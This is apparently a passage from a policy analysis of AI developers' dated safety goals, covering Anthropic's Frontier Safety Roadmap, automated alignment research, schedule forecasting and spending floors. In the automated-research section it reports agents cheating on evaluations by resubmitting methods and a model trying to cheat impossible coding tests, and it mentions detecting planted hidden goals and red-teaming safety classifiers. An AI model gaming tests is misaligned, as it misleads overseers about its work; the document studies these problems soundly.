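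He chose four years because he wanted a goal that felt achievable but would still produce something in time if AI progressed quickly. The date was therefore partly an estimate of when people would need the answer. A company can set such a date even if it can't predict how the research will go, as long as it also plans what to do if the answer isn't ready.

Filan asked what would happen if the team missed its goal. Leike replied that "we have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal". He was speaking in an interview and has since left OpenAI, so it is debatable whether his answer binds the company. But OpenAI could easily honour it by reporting in July 2027 whether the goal had been met, whatever the state of the research.

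### Interpretability by 2027

In his 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "a goal" of getting to the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Like the Superalignment aim, this is a target, not a guarantee. "By 2027" could mean before the year begins or at some point during it.

The essay also contains a more cautious forecast. Amodei would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, interpretability would become a true "MRI for AI", a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models. This forecast is compatible with the 2027 goal, since detecting most problems is easier than having a reliable scan for very advanced systems. But a reader who saw only the 2027 goal would get a more optimistic impression of his views.

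"Most model problems" is hard to test because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems. If researchers find 40, they might have found most of 50 or a small part of 1,000. Amodei describes an experiment that suggests a partial solution. One team at Anthropic deliberately put a flaw into a model, and several other teams tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some using interpretability tools. Anthropic could hide 20 different flaws in 20 models, add 20 models without hidden flaws, and publish how many flaws its tools caught and how many false alarms they raised. Finding 16 of 20 would be a clear result, although natural flaws might be harder to find than planted ones.

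By late 2026, interpretability was in regular use. In October, Anthropic called it an important part of its alignment assessments and noted that its recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, all included interpretability evidence. Lindsey adds that the team uses it to investigate why models have misbehaved, including in real cyber incidents.

The task has also become harder. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so researchers can learn less from reading what it writes and need to look inside the model more often. The models they examine are also more capable. Regular use of interpretability is progress towards the 2027 goal, but it doesn't mean researchers can reliably detect most problems. The goal is also an awkward measure of the team's work, since the team now puts less emphasis on understanding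 models completely.

### Whether automated researchers make dates more believable

If AI agents can do alignment research quickly and cheaply, a company might be able to promise results with more confidence. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one on a small model for about 30 minutes and shared the results.

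The agents reduced all ten problems, and the improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had also spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the problems. The agents outperformed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

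Making many attempts makes a deadline easier to meet. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of working. Five attempts give about a 10% chance that at least one works, and 150 give about 95%. But these figures hold only if the attempts are independent, and the agents tended to converge on similar methods. For flattery, 98% of their proposals used the same basic technique. If that technique had not worked, most of the 150 attempts would have failed together.

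Speed also depends on how long a problem takes to appear. At half an hour each, 150 training runs take about three days on one machine. Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each test took a week, 150 of them in a row would take almost three years. Some failures have no test because nobody has discovered them yet, so the agents have nothing to improve.

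Agents are less useful for deciding what to study. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested matched the experts' choice between two proposals 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) point out that for many of the tasks people hope AI will do to manage AI risks, there is no practical way to test the answer against reality.

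Deadlines could also encourage agents to produce convincing but wrong results. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. According to Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They expect mistakes in research done by AI to be harder for people to spot than mistakes in research done by humans.

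Anthropic calls the August results "early positive signals", which seems about right. They make it more reasonable to promise a lower flattery score on a named test by next March, but only slightly more reasonable to promise to solve alignment by then.

### Three steps at 80% each

A research schedule can be about as likely to fail as to succeed even when each step will probably finish on time. For example, a hypothetical developer, Alder, wants a method for removing hidden goals from its models. It has to build a test that finds hidden goals, find a training method that removes them, and then show that the method works on its largest model. Alder allows 12 months for each step and thinks each has an 80% chance of finishing on time if the previous one did. By those estimates, the chance that all three steps finish on time is about 51%.

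If each of the three steps has an 80% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all three do is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about 51%. With five such steps it would be 33%, and with ten it would be 11%. To have an 80% chance of finishing all three steps on time, Alder would need about a 93% chance on each one.

Adding time at the end of a schedule helps, but how much depends on why steps miss their dates. In the middle column below, every step that misses its date finishes six months late. In the last column, half of those steps finish six months late and the other half never work.

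| Deadline for the whole project | Chance of success if missed steps are only late | Chance of success if half of them never work |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 51% | 51% |
| 42 months | 90% | 70% |
| 48 months | 99% | 73% |
| 54 months | 100% | 73% |

If Alder were doing ordinary engineering, it could add six months and promise the result with reasonable confidence. In research, some steps may fail outright, so no deadline can raise the chance of success above 73%. Alder could try another method, but that would be a new project with its own uncertain schedule.

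The planning fallacy suggests that Alder's 80% is too high. If the true figure is 60% per step, its chance of finishing all three steps in 36 months is 22%.

### What a company can honestly promise

Alder shouldn't promise to remove hidden goals within three years, since it has only about an even chance of doing so. It can still make several useful promises about the same project:

| Promise | Chance that Alder can keep it |
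|---|---|
| Keep 20 researchers on the project for three years | Very high, because this is mostly Alder's choice |
| Run the first year's planned experiments and publish the results, good or bad | High |
| Have a working test for hidden goals within 12 months | 80% |
| Remove hidden goals from its largest model within 36 months | 51% |
| Report after 36 months what worked and what didn't | Very high |

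The promise of staff is easy to keep, but 20 people could spend three years on unproductive work. Publishing experiments, as the second promise requires, would show outsiders more and let them see early if the project is in trouble. Alder could reasonably promise the working test too, if it discloses a one in five chance of missing the date.

Alder can also publish the 51% as a forecast. A failure wouldn't prove the forecast wrong, because failure was almost as likely as success. But forecasts become easier to check as a company makes more of them. If Alder gives 20 separate goals an 80% chance each, it should meet about 16. If it meets only eight, it was probably far too optimistic, and people should discount its next forecast. Numerical forecasts are easier to check than phrases like the "moderate confidence" that Anthropic attaches to some of its dated goals.

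Alder has no good excuse for refusing to set a date for reporting failure. It can set one without knowing whether the research will succeed, as long as it will know more in three years than it does today. The report should come before any decision that depends on the research. If Alder plans to release a much more capable model in month 30, a report in month 36 that it still can't remove hidden goals would come too late to affect the release.

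## Putting dates, milestones and measures into safety pledges

A company can publish dates for its safety work without guaranteeing that it will meet them. Anthropic has done this since February 2026, and enough of its dates have passed to show what happens when a developer sets deadlines for its own safety pledges.

### How Anthropic's Roadmap works

When Anthropic stopped setting out ever-stricter safety levels, it moved its concrete plans into a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap began with eight goals covering security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy (Anthropic, 2026). Each goal has a target date, and Anthropic also stated how confident it was about several of them. The company grades itself, logs every change and archives the old wording.

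Anthropic hopes the Roadmap will be a "forcing function", meaning a source of pressure that gets busy departments with different managers to work on the same thing. The pressure comes entirely from publicity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to discussing missed goals and changes to the Roadmap in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, but sets no other penalty for missing a goal. The company may also change the goals, although it "will strive to avoid" making one less ambitious simply because it can't carry it out.

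The public version leaves out some details that could help attackers or competitors. All full-time employees can read the complete version, so hundreds of people could notice if a public grade looked too generous.

### What happened to the goals

This table includes the goals that Anthropic added later. The newest entry in its log, as of 24 November 2026, is from 19 October.

| Goal | First target date | Changes | Outcome |
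|---|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | None | Finished 29 March; no dated successor |
| Choose and start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Reported complete on 2 April, with two projects |
| First phase of a mock secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", without matching physical security |
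| Prototype for proving which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Renamed | "Broadly achieved" in full |
| Policy roadmap for governments | 1 July 2026 | None | Met, by Anthropic's account |
| Measures to uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Publication rule loosened in July | Retired 19 October, partly done |
| Red-teaming that outperforms outside testers | 1 January 2027 | None | Completed 6 October 2026 |
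| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Central records and AI monitoring of internal development | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Broad security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Two areas added in October | Open |
| Proposal on outside evaluators inside AI companies | 15 December 2026 | Added in October | Open |
| Policy options for controlling the pace of AI | 15 January 2027 | Added in October | Open |

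Anthropic has closed seven goals. By its own grading it achieved six of them, at least broadly, and retired one.

The red-teaming goal is the clearest success. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways past the classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. It wanted an internal method that would do better than all the outsiders combined, but warned that this was "a research problem". By October, Anthropic had built an automated system and tried it on eight questions against three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests took weeks or months.

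Readers can follow that result because Anthropic named the comparison in advance and published a score. But Anthropic also judged the comparison itself, and it hasn't yet published the detailed account it plans. An independent grader would probably have asked why the published comparison mentions only classifiers for biological weapons when the original goal also covered chemical weapons.

The policy goal was easy to check because anyone can see whether a document exists. Anthropic (2026) counted a framework dated June 2026 towards the goal, which had a target date of 1 July. The framework proposes that governments require developers to test their most capable models, bring in external evaluators and disclose risks.

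### Where the dates gave way

On 5 May, Anthropic postponed the deadline for the first phase of its mock secure research environment from 15 May to 30 September. The project was meant to simulate, on a very small scale, how the company would work under extreme security, with isolated networks and similarly strong physical protection. Anthropic said that the same people could do more good by speeding up its ordinary security improvements. That may well be right, and the Roadmap allows this kind of change in priorities.

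In October Anthropic said it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the project. It had built prototype environments and listed the controls it would need, but it "did not focus on" physical security. This omission doesn't prove that Anthropic missed the goal, because the first phase called only for a list of components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Anthropic's update describes the list and some tests of lost productivity but gives no timelines, so outsiders can't tell whether it finished the analysis.

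Anthropic seems to have learned from the project. In May, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, but by October it was planning to run some of its models in isolated environments in the near future.

Anthropic met its data retention goal on time but did not replace it, which left the public with less information. The company says it is now carrying out a major project to improve data retention for certain future models, but outsiders have no completion date to hold it to.

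The alignment goal had the untidiest ending. It concerned Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's public statement of how its models should behave. Anthropic planned to keep the public text current, check a sample of its training data against it, and thoroughly test its own arguments that its models are safe, for example by using deliberately misaligned models. The goal was due on 1 October, and Anthropic retired it 18 days later:

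| Part of the goal | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|
| Keep the public Constitution up to date | Done, and it will continue |
| Check a sample of training data | Done at first, then stopped as a routine because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed |
| Use interpretability in alignment assessments | Done for all recent system cards |
| Thoroughly test its safety arguments | Done, but "not as extensively as we had intended" |

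Dropping a check that finds nothing new is sensible, but testing the safety arguments less than planned is a shortfall, which the word "retired" understates. Anthropic had said it was highly confident in the parts of its assessments that didn't depend on interpretability, which presumably included much of this testing. It was only moderately confident in the interpretability parts, and those went better.

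Anthropic had also loosened part of the goal in July, in what it called a clarification. It had promised to update the public Constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates, but the 90 days now start when it deploys a model trained on the new text. If Anthropic revised the text on 1 March and deployed the model on 1 August, its deadline would move from 30 May to 30 October. One argument for the change is that publishing rules no deployed model has been trained on could mislead people, but the public may have to wait much longer to see revisions.

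Alignment is now the only one of the Roadmap's four areas with no target date, and it is the area closest to the safety research that the White House signatories promised to advance. Anthropic says it is reflecting on which alignment goals would be most effective, and makes an open-ended pledge to publish more about its thinking "in the future".

### Karnofsky's case for achievable goals

Holden Karnofsky, who according to Williams and Freund led the development of the 2026 policy, believes that public goals a company can reach produce more safety work than hard commitments it can't meet. He helped devise the original idea for such policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic.

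Karnofsky's main evidence is how staff responded to different targets. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to make its models hard to jailbreak for anyone seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. That required researchers to build classifiers, engineers to run them cheaply, and other staff to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked. Karnofsky thinks they cooperated because everyone knew that the company had publicly declared the goal and that its leaders supported it. The next level of safeguards seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers, which he did not think Anthropic could achieve in time without pausing for perhaps years. Staff could try projects that were unlikely to succeed, or make small improvements and hope, and they lost their sense of urgency.

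Karnofsky compares this to a runner who goes faster when trying to beat a personal best than when trying to break the world record. Goal-setting experiments give him some support, since hard goals stop helping once they are out of people's reach. He adds that the company must also not come to regret the goal. For example, a firm commitment to protect model weights might draw effort away from dull security repairs that would prevent more attacks.

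He doesn't think a goal needs a drastic penalty. If a team misses a public target, the company is embarrassed, its leaders are annoyed and the team's performance reviews suffer. He concedes that this is a weaker incentive than having to stop training new models, and that nobody yet knows whether the Roadmap will work as well as the old commitments did.

That concession matters because his best example fits both explanations. The jailbreak target was achievable, but it also came with a threat, since Anthropic's old policy barred the company from releasing a sufficiently dangerous model without the safeguards. The target's success is good evidence for choosing achievable targets, but it doesn't show that a company would make the same effort without the threat.

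### Habryka, Mowshowitz and GovAI

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, agrees that the old policy was unworkable and thinks Anthropic should never have published it. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and he objects that this reputation won them acceptance among people worried about AI. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes several of Habryka's comments in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published in his newsletter, thezvi.

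Habryka therefore wants Anthropic to stop using the word "commitment" for plans it may revise, and to say it is "intending" to carry them out. When an Anthropic employee described the new policy as an attempt to find out which firm commitments work best, he replied, "It's not a firm commitment if you are just playing around with different commitments." This is partly an argument about words, but someone who hears "commitment" may take a job or drop a demand for regulation because of it.

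In the second part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He accepts that it was better for Anthropic to abandon its old promises openly than to break them silently later. But he objects that the public aspirations replacing them, while making a company more likely to act, are "weak precommitment devices" once it changes its mind. Only public anger enforced the old promises, and he thinks Anthropic treated that anger as a reason to make fewer promises.

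The record so far supports both Karnofsky and Mowshowitz. Anthropic met a difficult research target almost three months early, though it might have built the same system without a public date. When it preferred to do something else, as with the mock research environment, it departed from the plan despite the date. Setting a date did force the company to explain itself publicly, which the White House signatories have never had to do for their promise to advance safety research.

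Mowshowitz had doubted the value of the Risk Reports, which are part of the new system. In August 2026 he wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong, and that Anthropic was disclosing a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that it could have withheld.

Williams and Freund, of GovAI, disliked the 2026 policy at first and then warmed to it. They think the Roadmap makes it easier to judge whether Anthropic's plans are realistic, because the old policy never explained how the company would reach its highest standards. They are less happy that Anthropic "sets its own goals, judges its own progress, and decides what to redact". They suggest that it commit to minimum staffing or investment for the Roadmap's safety goals, which they consider a fairly easy way to make it more accountable. With such a minimum, Anthropic could still have retired its alignment goal in October, but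 the public would have known how many people would keep working on alignment.

### What each proposal would add

Other proposals supply different missing parts of an open-ended pledge, and each has a cost and a weakness.

| Missing part | Proposal | Main cost | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | State the goal and what evidence would prove it | Negotiations take longer | Choose an easy test |
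| Reporting date | Publish a report after six months | Staff time | List good deeds that don't match the promise |
| Amount | Spend a minimum share of the research budget on safety | Money may go to weak projects | Relabel other work as safety |
| Independent check | Let outsiders examine the evidence | Outsiders see company secrets | Limit what they may judge |
| Penalty | Require frameworks by law | Paperwork, and more cautious promises | Put little in the legal document |

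Besides exact goals and tests of completion, Wang and colleagues want commitments to fit the company. In 2024 the White House obtained promises on sexual images made or shared without consent, with different duties for Meta and Microsoft because they run different platforms. Similarly, a company that trains its own large models might promise to run safety experiments on them, while one that mostly builds products on other companies' models might promise to fund outside safety researchers.

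They also recommend that companies publish what they have done for each commitment, for example in a report six months after making it. The report should also help readers tell whether the company did anything it would not have done anyway. On that schedule, the first White House signatories would have reported in January 2024. If OpenAI had followed the same rule for its compute pledge, it would have had to publish a figure that month or leave an obvious gap, about four months before it closed the Superalignment team.

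Without a set format, a company can easily fill a report with actions that don't show it kept a particular promise. Wang and colleagues found that Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information with other companies and governments by publishing material about its models, which was a separate promise. Salesforce took credit for a programme that rewards people who report security flaws, without saying that the programme covered its AI systems. A standard form with one line for each promise and a space for "not done" would help.

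### Spending floors

A pledge to "invest in safety research" is much clearer if it sets a minimum level of spending. In 2023, a group of researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called on major AI companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use.

As far as anyone can tell, it is also a long way from current practice, even if Anthropic's figure of about 6% of research compute is conservative.

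Suppose Rowan, the invented developer from earlier sections, spends $200 million of its $4 billion research budget, or 5%, on safety. To close the gap and reach a third without a bigger budget, it would have to raise safety spending to $1.33 billion and cut everything else by about 30%. To reach a third without cutting anything, it would have to add $1.7 billion of safety work, for a total of $1.9 billion out of $5.7 billion. Either way, it would need to find several times as many good safety projects, and probably people to run them, in a field where experienced researchers often disagree about which projects are worth doing.

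The higher the minimum share of research spending that must go to safety, the more tempted companies will be to relabel other work as safety. "Safety and ethical use" could include content moderation, legal compliance and much ordinary product testing. A company could also shrink the total, for instance by moving its largest training runs from the research budget to operations. A lower minimum that rises each year would be easier to meet honestly. So would a rule that safety's share can't fall below its present level, although that rewards companies that now spend almost nothing on safety.

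### Outside checks

Under its policy, Anthropic already commissions a third party about once a year to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer might confirm that Anthropic had posted an update on its alignment goal without judging whether it had tested its safety arguments thoroughly.

Anthropic must get a fuller review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request this review. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

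Karnofsky gives two reasons for going slowly. A reviewer who has seen secret information could criticise the company unfairly, and the company could not answer fully without revealing the secrets. Independent reviewers are also scarce, partly because Anthropic's employees may become major donors to the nonprofits best qualified for the job. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could encourage new organisations to form by promising to work with them. Anthropic has since agreed to let independent evaluators work inside the company.

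An outside reviewer could start by grading the Roadmap. They would read the unredacted goals, look at the evidence and mark each part as met, partly met or missed. This would take much less access than judging whether a new model is safe, because most of the goals concern finished documents and working systems.

### Reporting laws

Some developers now have to publish safety frameworks whether or not they have made any pledges. Anthropic cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU AI Act, and says its own policy helped inform such rules.

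SB 53 includes several elements that voluntary pledges lack. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, review it every year, and publish its reasons within 30 days of a material change. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's law imposes broadly similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Companies that sign the EU code agree to write a framework and report on their models. They also agree to give the people who manage serious risks appropriate staff, money and computing power, but the code doesn't specify how much.

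None of the three sets a minimum for safety research. They would help the public see how a developer manages dangerous models, but a company could comply with all three and still leave a pledge like "we will invest in safety research" as vague as before.

Penalties also give companies a reason to promise less, because if a developer can be fined for departing from its framework, its lawyers will prefer one that is easy to comply with. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and keeps its more ambitious goals in voluntary documents. Mowshowitz wondered whether Anthropic called the Roadmap's contents "goals" to avoid violating SB 53 or RAISE, but he offered no evidence, and Anthropic has given other reasons. Still, under this arrangement, missing a Roadmap date probably breaks no law. Lying about a missed date might, because SB 53 also forbids materially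 false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

### Rewriting "we will invest in safety research"

Rowan's pledge needs an amount, a baseline, a milestone, a reporting date and a rule for changes. At the end of 2026, having spent $50 million of its $1 billion research budget on safety that year, it could replace the old sentence with this:

> In each year from 2027 to 2029, Rowan will spend at least 5% of its research budget on safety research, and never less than $50 million. The baseline is 2026, when it spent $50 million out of $1 billion. Rowan will define "safety research" and "research budget" as it did in 2026. Work that also makes models more capable does not count, and Rowan will report it separately. By 30 June 2028, Rowan will try its three best methods for finding hidden goals on 40 test models, 20 of which have a hidden goal, and publish all the results. By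 31 March each year, Rowan will publish the previous year's spending and its progress towards completing these tests. An independent auditor will check the spending. Rowan may change this pledge if it publishes the new wording and its reasons at least 90 days in advance. No change can lower the amount for a year that has already begun. If Rowan misses an amount or a date, it will record the miss, even if it later changes the pledge.

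The amount has two parts because a percentage and a fixed sum fail in different circumstances:

| Year | Research budget | 5% of the budget | What Rowan owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $2 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2028 | $4 billion | $200 million | $200 million |
| 2029 | $800 million | $40 million | $50 million |

The fixed sum alone would let Rowan quadruple its research without spending more on safety, while the percentage alone would let it cut safety spending below the 2026 level in a bad year. Because the amount applies to each year separately, Rowan also can't leave nearly all the spending until the end, as the literal wording of OpenAI's compute pledge might allow.

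The milestone is there because money alone proves little. It commits Rowan to an experiment, which it can schedule, and not to a discovery.

Under Rowan's rule for changes, the May deadline for the mock research environment in Anthropic's Roadmap would have stayed on record as missed, because Anthropic announced the delay only ten days beforehand. The company could still have moved its staff for the same good reason, and readers would have seen that the project finished its first phase about four and a half months late. The alignment goal would have been recorded as partly missed before Anthropic retired it.

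The new wording has drawbacks for Rowan. It has to pay an auditor and let competitors estimate its research budget, though it could publish only the percentage and have the auditor confirm that spending stayed above $50 million. If it can't hire enough good researchers, it may have to choose between reporting a miss and funding weak projects. Reporting a miss with a convincing explanation would be better, and critics should treat it as better, because otherwise companies will learn to waste money on weak projects to meet their pledges.

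Rowan could still cancel the whole pledge for later years with 90 days' notice, since only a contract or a law could prevent that. It could also meet every numerical target with dull research. The EU's rule on environmental claims, which asks for a similar plan with targets, resources and outside checks, has the same limit. Anyone who agrees with Bengio and Hinton will think 5% is far too low, but the pledge would at least give them and Rowan a specific number to argue about.
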